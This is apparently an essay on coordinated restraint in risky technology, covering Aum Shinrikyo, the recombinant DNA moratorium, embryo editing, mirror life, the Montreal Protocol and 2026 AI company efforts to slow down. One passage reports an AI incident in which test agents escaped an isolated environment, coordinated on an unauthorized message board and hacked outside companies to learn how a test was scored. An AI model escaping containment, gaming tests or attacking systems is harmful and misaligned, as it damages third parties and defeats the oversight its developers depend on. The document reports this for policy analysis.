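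Between 1990 and 1995 the cult tried several times to carry out biological attacks, which caused no known deaths. Its chemical attack in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 killed eight people. On March 20, 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people by the usual count and injuring thousands. A fourteenth victim died in 2020. The police raided the cult's main compound in force only after the subway attack.

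This history can be read as reassuring. Aum had more money than almost any terrorist group, years to work and little interference, and its biological program still failed. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that developing biological weapons depends on hands-on experience and well-managed teams, which money and published knowledge cannot easily replace.

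Others think Aum failed for reasons that a different group might avoid. Asahara gave important jobs to loyal followers rather than to the best-qualified ones, and few people could tell him that a project was going badly. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a study published in 2011. They compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded.

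The disagreement is mainly about whether Aum's weaknesses were unique to the group. Many of them seem likely to recur, because a group that plans mass murder has to work in secret, trust few people and recruit from the small number willing to take part. This suggests that groups both able and willing to carry out such an attack are rarer than one would expect from the number of people with the right training. But Aum is only one case, from a time when a group had to find its own experts. Better AI advice might make up for some missing expertise, though it would help less if the group's leader doesn't want to hear bad news.

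## Scientists who stopped their own work: recombinant DNA, embryo editing and mirror life

Few biologists want to hurt anyone, but their experiments could cause an accident or give a group like Aum Shinrikyo a method it could never have found itself. Biologists have occasionally agreed to a professional moratorium on certain work, with no treaty or inspectors to enforce it. In the 1970s, they kept to a moratorium on recombinant DNA work, but a norm against editing human embryos for pregnancy failed in 2018. Biologists are now trying to establish a moratorium on mirror life, which nobody can make yet.

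### The 1974 letter

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumors in animals. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that these genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put them into bacteria, but he couldn't be certain his staff were safe, so he held off.

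By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Other laboratories began asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry such genes into bacteria. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of them planned the tumor virus experiments that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. His restraint would achieve little if others did the experiments anyway.

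In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in *Science* in which they asked scientists everywhere to put off two sets of experiments. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for careful thought before anyone put other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would hold up some worthwhile research.

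Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this could be checked only for work that other scientists could see. The Soviet Union was starting its secret germ weapons program at about the same time.

### What replaced the pause

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the research should resume under safeguards matched to the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

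| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that might put germs into the air |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs from drifting out, organisms that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, organisms that tests show cannot spread |

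Scientists were still not allowed to copy toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs, or to grow more than ten liters of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A liter of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 might survive a spill. Physical barriers and the limit on volume therefore still mattered.

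The Asilomar participants had wanted standards that started strict and could change as people learned more. Within a few years, researchers had found little sign of danger. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

### Why the stop held

The moratorium delayed scientists by less than a year, and their rivals were waiting too. The letter appeared in July, and the meeting took place seven months later. Everyone also knew that the pause would end with a meeting to decide which experiments were safe enough and under what precautions.

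Few laboratories could do the work, and many of those depended on colleagues for plasmids. The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so it could later enforce its guidelines by withholding money. The signers were unusually credible because two of them, Cohen and Boyer, were giving up a lead in a field they had helped create. In 1939, by contrast, Joliot doubted that Szilard's secrecy scheme had such backing.

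All these conditions were present at once, so it is hard to tell which were essential. The moratorium also ended before commercial interests could put much pressure on it. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the resulting patents eventually earned about $255 million. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. Using the uncertified plasmid breached the guidelines rather than the moratorium, but it suggests that a long ban would have been much harder to keep.

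### Who set the terms

Critics complained that the scientists who wanted to do the research also decided how dangerous it was. The organizers of Asilomar kept the discussion to safety and left out both biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA but passed none. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied the question. The panel recommended letting the experiments proceed with some extra precautions, and the city passed an ordinance in 1977. So outsiders could reach a reasonable judgment without stopping the field, which weakens the case for leaving the decision to experts.

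Leaving out weapons made agreement easier, but it meant the safeguards, such as airlocks and weakened bacteria, addressed only accidents. They don't stop a government from releasing something dangerous on purpose.

Other critics complained instead that the precautions were excessive, since the feared harms never appeared. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later called the moratorium a mistake. The lack of accidents after the NIH relaxed its rules suggests that the risk was low. The earlier lack of accidents is weaker evidence, because the strict rules may have prevented them. Berg and his colleagues could not have known in 1974 that the risk was low. Finding out more was worth a delay of seven months, though the same argument would not justify a delay of 20 years.

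### He Jiankui and the edited embryos

Embryo editing was harder to stop than recombinant DNA work because far more people could do it. From 2012 on, CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made it cheap to change genes. A change made in an embryo can pass to all later generations. In December 2015, the organizers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to its use.

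In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make the girls resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already reliably prevent its transmission to a child, so the edit offered little medical benefit and exposed the girls to unknown risks. A third edited child was born the next year.

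Nearly all scientists who spoke publicly condemned the experiment, so the norm was broad, but broad support did little to protect it. This is the unilateralist's curse again, where one actor can take a step that everyone else rejects. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each capable laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ignoring a norm. With 20 laboratories and a seven-month pause, as might have been the case in 1974, the chance that at least one does so is about 1%. With 500 laboratories over three years, it is about 78%. A norm that must hold for years among many laboratories therefore needs much better compliance than a short pause among a few.

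The embryo norm was also vaguer than the 1974 moratorium. Nobody was responsible for deciding when editing was safe enough or when society agreed, and He Jiankui maintained that his work met published ethical principles. Several American scientists knew of his plan beforehand, and some advised against it, but none alerted the public.

He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000) for illegal medical practice. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China's existing rules forbade pregnancies from edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty, so in 2021 the government made implanting an edited embryo a crime.

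The norm held in the short run. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced similar plans in 2019, but his country's health ministry called them premature. The organizers of a 2023 summit in London said that editing embryos for pregnancy was still unacceptable, and by the end of 2025 nobody else had announced a birth. It is unclear how much of this restraint came from the prison sentence and how much from the condemnation.

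Commercial investment may put more pressure on the norm than He Jiankui did. Several American start-ups announced plans in 2025 to develop embryo editing, and in May of that year three gene therapy organizations called for a ten-year moratorium. One of the start-ups, Preventive, had raised $30 million and said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless research showed that the method was safe. A company with investors has more reason than a university laboratory to conclude that such conditions have been met.

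### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. Mirror life would consist entirely of the opposite forms. It doesn't exist, and evolution could not turn ordinary life into it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror life. They included two Nobel laureates and researchers from China, India, Brazil, Europe and the United States. Some had spent years hoping to make mirror bacteria. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues say in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that most of them doubted the danger at first. They became worried because immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognize many germs by the shape of their molecules. Mirror bacteria might therefore escape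 both, spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in many species.

Adamala and colleagues asked for a ban on research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and asked funders to declare that they would not pay for it. They also asked that nobody produce a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They made no exception for bacteria designed to die outside the laboratory, because someone else could remove the safeguard. But they opposed new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as drugs.

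Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that short mirror proteins had provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) reports that experts convened by the British government's chief scientific adviser in January 2025 agreed that some antibiotics could help. They added that mirror bacteria might be less able than ordinary bacteria to harm a host, but that nobody could treat whole ecosystems with antibiotics. Perrin's points are therefore more reassuring about patients than about crops and wildlife.

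The uncertainty would matter more if stopping meant giving up large benefits. If mirror bacteria had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, their benefits would have to exceed a hundredth of the damage to justify making them. Adamala and colleagues think the benefits are small because chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways. The British experts were less sure, noting that chemists cannot yet produce some promising molecules in large amounts and that mirror bacteria might.

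### Laboratories, funders and governments respond

Common Dreams reports that Kate Adamala, the first author of the warning, had been trying to create a mirror cell but gave it up after studying the risks. In 2025 two of her co-authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks.

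The European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019. In November 2025, however, the American organization Renaissance Philanthropy publicly refused to support any attempt to create mirror organisms. The Sloan Foundation, which funds research on building cells, has a similar policy.

Governments moved more slowly. The British meeting recommended preventing mirror organisms that can reproduce, but its conclusions were not government policy. In February 2026 a Chinese arms control association and the American Nuclear Threat Initiative jointly declared that nobody should ever create such organisms. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international "red lines" well before the technology becomes feasible.

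The United States went furthest. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, prohibits federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Violators can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The NIH had the same leverage in the 1970s, but private money is now much more important in biology. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require further law. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in September that no government had yet banned mirror life research by law. It also quoted the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of stricter oversight, who thought the wider policy on dangerous germs was so uncertain that it could turn out either too loose or too strict.

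Other countries could also see one country's ban as an attempt to get ahead. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work with other countries, especially China, and warns that an agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it is meant to prevent. Secrecy would make this worse, as it may have done with Soviet germ weapons.

### Stopping before anyone profits

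Mirror bacteria are unusually easy to give up. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the warning, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. Anyone who believes the warning has little reason to race to build them, whatever others do. No company sells mirror bacteria, so a ban would not put anyone out of business or reduce the value of anyone's patents. The AI employees who called for slower development in 2026, by contrast, worked for companies that already had customers and investors.

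This advantage could disappear if a mirror drug became valuable and bacteria were the cheapest way to make it. Scientists already disagree about whether some complex mirror components are useful tools or steps too close to a living cell. Oehm wants to set the limit well short of mirror bacteria, so that slightly exceeding it would not be a disaster. But a stricter limit also restricts more of the useful work. Some speakers at a 2026 US National Academies workshop thought it was too early to choose any measures.

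Waiting for better evidence is reasonable as long as it arrives before anyone can make mirror life. Most estimates put that 10 to 30 years away, which is far more time than Berg had, but a moratorium would also have to last far longer than the seven months his did. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects further progress to make the work cheaper and simpler, so more people could attempt it. No laboratory can make mirror life today, but laws and controls on key materials will need to be in place by the time hundreds can, because a promise among scientists did not stop He Jiankui and would be about as weak here.

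## The Montreal Protocol: a treaty that made joining pay

Unlike mirror bacteria, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already a large business when scientists learned they were dangerous. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam because they are stable and don't burn. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because it comes out of each round of reactions unchanged. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, recall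 that the damage was far worse than forecast.

CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so a country that gives them up bears the cost alone but shares the benefit with everyone. Negotiators needed terms that would make countries want to join anyway.

### What the treaty required

Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from 1993 and 50 percent from 1998. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials can calculate it from factory and customs records.

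The treaty would take effect only after at least 11 parties, together responsible for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. A country that ratified early therefore didn't risk paying for cuts while most of the world made none.

Members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty. Later they stopped selling CFCs to those countries and buying products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. Countries outside the treaty were exempt if they could show they were making the same cuts. LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* also describes a procedure for suspending the rights of members that break the rules.

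Poorer countries had ten extra years to make the cuts, but China and India still stayed out. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay poorer countries' costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, members agreed in November 2026 on a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, about half of it left over from earlier years.

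The treaty was also designed to be revised. Expert panels report at least every four years, and members can vote to speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, a decision that binds every member. In 1990 they decided to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their deadline to 1996. Adding new chemicals takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. But under the trade rules published by the Ozone Secretariat, a country that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical.

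The most recent amendment, adopted in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These replaced CFCs and do little harm to ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

### Barrett's self-enforcing treaties

Because no authority stands above states, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concludes that a treaty has to enforce itself. Members must do better by staying in than by leaving, and they must be willing to carry out any punishment they threaten. Barrett's models suggest that environmental treaties achieve little when many countries share a problem. In those models, the only way members can punish a country for leaving is to cut their own pollution by less, which hurts them too.

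Suppose ten countries are considering a treaty. Joining lowers a country's payoff by 4, and each member's cuts raise every country's payoff by 1, including its own. If *k* other countries have joined, a country gets (*k* + 1) − 4 = *k* − 3 by joining and *k* by staying out. Staying out is always better by 3, so nobody joins and everyone gets 0. If all ten joined, each would get 10 − 4 = 6, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

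Now let members restrict trade, so that an outsider loses 0.8 for every member. Staying out is then worth *k* − 0.8*k*, or 0.2*k*. Joining is better if *k* − 3 is more than 0.2*k*, which means that *k* must be more than 3.75. A country therefore gains by joining once four others are in:

| Other countries in | Join | Stay out, no trade restrictions | Stay out, with trade restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
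| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 1.8 |

With five members, no country gains by leaving, because a member gets 1 and would get 0.8 outside. Each further country also gains by joining. But if no country has joined, the first to join gets −3, so having no treaty is also stable. The trade restrictions have turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

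A minimum-participation clause removes the risk of ratifying first. If the treaty takes effect only when five countries have ratified it, the first four lose nothing while they wait, and the fifth raises its payoff from 0 to 1. Ratifying is then never worse than refusing, whatever the others do.

In theory, such a clause could work without trade restrictions. If the treaty required all ten countries, each would get 6 if they all joined and 0 if any refused. But a country that held out might doubt that the other nine would give up, because they could still get 5 each by going ahead on their own. The country that held out would then get 9 for doing nothing. With trade restrictions, it would get only 1.8.

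The restrictions have to be strong enough. If an outsider lost only 0.3 per member, a country facing nine members would lose 2.7 in trade by staying out but save 3, so it would stay out. The threat must also be believable, since members lose trade too. Montreal's restrictions were believable partly because they also kept CFC production from moving abroad, as members wanted. Once every country has joined, members no longer have to restrict trade.

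### The results so far

Every country in the United Nations has ratified the treaty, and the Ozone Secretariat says that members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The atmosphere responds much more slowly, because some of these gases last for decades or longer. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, UN bodies and other partners, reports that the chlorine entering the stratosphere fell by only 11.5% from its 1993 peak to 2020. It projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

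The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress because it also depends on the weather. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because unusual winds kept a large area over Antarctica cold (NOAA, 2026). It would have been about 3.5 million square kilometers larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 level. The level of these chemicals is a better measure. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that since 2000 it has fallen over Antarctica about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole.

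The treaty also has a loophole, an exemption for chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that the escaping chemicals are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these chemicals and space debris could together delay the recovery by up to a decade.

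### How scientists caught a violation

By 2010 all members were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a gas used mainly in insulating foam. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that its level in the air was falling more slowly than expected. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, to roughly 67,000 tonnes. Old foam and refrigerators always leak some CFC-11, but those leaks could not easily explain such a rise, so somebody was probably making the gas again.

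Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan recorded high levels of CFC-11 when the wind came from eastern China, and scientists used weather models to trace the gas to its source. Investigators from an environmental group also found Chinese foam makers who said they were using it. The Chinese government then inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. Global emissions fell to about 45,000 tonnes in 2019 and stayed there in 2020. NOAA's 2022 assessment attributes about 60% of the fall to eastern China, give or take 30 percentage points.

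NOAA estimates that the illegal production will delay the recovery of polar ozone by up to three years. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* calculates that emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would have delayed the Antarctic recovery by well over a decade if they had continued.

The violation stopped without anyone cutting off China's trade. It probably helped that the foam makers were breaking Chinese law as well as the treaty, so the government had little reason to protect them. The Soviet germ weapons program, by contrast, was the government's own. The CFC-11 case is good evidence that outsiders can detect cheating without inspectors, but weaker evidence that a treaty can stop a government that wants to cheat.

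Detection does not always lead to a remedy, either. Emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product, were about 17,200 tonnes in 2019 according to atmospheric measurements, but 2,200 tonnes according to estimates based on countries' reports and known factory controls. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* finds that emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 30% by 2023. But a gap remained when the members met in November 2026. They asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily, but failed to agree on how to run new monitoring stations. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing.

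### Was Montreal an easy case?

Some economists argue that voluntary treaties only write down what countries would have done anyway, and Montreal looks like an example. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, could expect to sell the replacements. The preamble of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* mentions controls that countries had already adopted. The United States, for example, had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1988, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country made the same cuts.

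The United States therefore had good reason to cut its emissions whatever others did. In the ten-country example, a country that got 5 instead of 1 from its own cuts would join even if no others did. If four countries were in that position, the trade restrictions would bring in the other six. Something like this probably happened. Rich countries' own reasons to cut emissions explain why there was a treaty, but the trade restrictions and the fund better explain why nearly every poor country joined it.

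*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) tested the skeptics' claim by comparing expected CFC emissions with and without cooperation, and concluded that the treaty did make a difference. The treaty also helped bring about the substitutes. In 1987 many uses of CFCs had no replacement on the market, and NOAA's 2022 assessment credits the controls with stimulating the development of new ones. Companies had more reason to invest in replacements once they knew their customers would have to switch.

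### Why climate agreements have done less

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions but did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Barrett says in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* that the agreement fails to assure countries that others will do their part. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the annual climate talks ended in November 2026 without agreement on a proposed "pact".

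Copying Montreal's trade restrictions in a climate treaty would be difficult. Few products contained CFCs, but nearly everything a country sells takes energy to make, and much of that energy comes from fossil fuels. Restrictions broad enough to matter would also hurt the members badly, so outsiders might not believe that members would impose them. One alternative is to negotiate separate agreements on single gases or industries, like the Kigali Amendment on HFCs.

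### What an AI agreement could copy

An AI agreement could have a minimum-participation clause based on compute, much as Montreal's was based on CFC consumption. For example, it could take effect only when countries with 80% of the world's advanced AI chips had ratified it. Officials could estimate each country's stock of chips from production, imports and exports, as they do for CFC consumption, although smuggling would make the figures less reliable.

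Members could also restrict trade by refusing to sell outsiders the most advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. It is uncertain how well such pressure would work on China. In place of Montreal's fund, members could offer access to AI services and help with safety to countries that held back. But an AI agreement would have to be revised far more often than every four years. The hacking ability that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 was available in a downloadable model seven months later.

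Only a few countries matter, which should help. Gan (2026) notes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a large stake in common, and that a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. But with so few countries, the agreement could fail if one refused.

AI has no equivalent of the replacement chemicals. A refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold, and DuPont could sell the coolant. An AI company that stops building stronger models has no safer product that does the same work, unless safety research produces one. It is also much less clear that a country would gain by restraining itself alone, since a rival's AI could still cause a catastrophe.

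Staying outside an AI agreement could also be far more profitable. In the ten-country example, a country gets 6 if it joins nine others and 1.8 if it stays out. If being the only one still racing were worth an extra 5, the country would get 6.8 by staying out, and the trade restrictions would no longer be enough to make it join. Outsiders would have to lose about 0.9 per member, instead of 0.8, for joining to be the better choice.

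Finally, scientists in other countries can measure CFCs in the air, but they have no such evidence of a secret training run. Even with that evidence, about six years passed between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and the public report of it. The ozone layer could still recover after such a delay, only more slowly, whereas six years of undetected cheating could decide a race to build more powerful AI.

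## The 2026 attempt by AI companies to slow down together

AI companies could slow down without waiting for a treaty. A handful of them build nearly all of the most capable models. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that development might have to slow down. By early December Anthropic had postponed training a model, and six companies had promised to hire outside auditors. But no two companies had announced an agreement to limit how fast they develop AI.

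### Two plans from 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading lab stopped. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, about four months later. Most signers had no frontier models to give up, unlike two signers of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, who were giving up a lead in their own field.

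Later that year Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a different scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. The developers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
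5. They resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

In this scheme, a test result triggers the pause, so developers who disagree about how dangerous AI is today can still agree on what would change their minds. But the scheme relies on developers to report their own failures, and it makes needless pauses more likely. If the industry tests 20 models a year, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, the chance of at least one needless industry-wide pause that year is about 64%. Alaga and Schuett considered four versions, from purely voluntary pauses to a legal requirement, and warned that a pact among competitors might break competition law.

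### From "untenable" to a petition

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thought stopping AI or slowing it substantially was "untenable". He argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one company stopped, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and that if all companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

On June 4 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a way for countries to coordinate a worldwide pause on AI, according to Axios. It disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to pause, but did not pause its own work.

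In July OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. During a test of hacking ability, its agents had escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies. OpenAI said the agents were looking for the test answers. The evaluation group METR investigated in August and concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, so at least one leading lab did stop for a while, in response to an accident and not under an agreement.

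A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published their petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei among the signers, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. The petition says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the whole frontier, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now, so competitors could easily sign it together, but their signatures reveal little about who would accept a limit on their own work.

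### Amodei's three steps

Amodei had changed his mind by September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, no better behaved but more capable, could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

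He still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can study how this happens and test remedies. He believes even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

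His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would embed a team of outside evaluators, with ongoing access like that of employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks already work alongside resident government supervisors in a similar way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it said it would take whatever others did.

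The order matters because competitors have little reason to believe each other's reports, and the embedded evaluators could later verify a limit on speed. An evaluator who can read internal documents and talk to staff could tell whether a company had moved computing power away from capability research. The evaluator's findings would be less credible if the company could end the arrangement at any time.

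OpenAI was also making concessions. Altman had said in July that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare, and that OpenAI had helped word the petition. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors.

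### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump met the heads of large technology companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies promised to keep their AI from hacking into other systems and to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary.

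The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the White House published some, described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have convened an independent board committee that will review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

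None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord could make a later limit easier to agree on, because all six companies would already have auditors. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may pick a lenient one, and auditors who check a company against its own standards can't make those standards strict. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

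### Six weeks and fourteen days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", but announces several steps that Anthropic is taking alone. The company has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. No security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic plans to use the time to protect the models from theft and improve their alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then.

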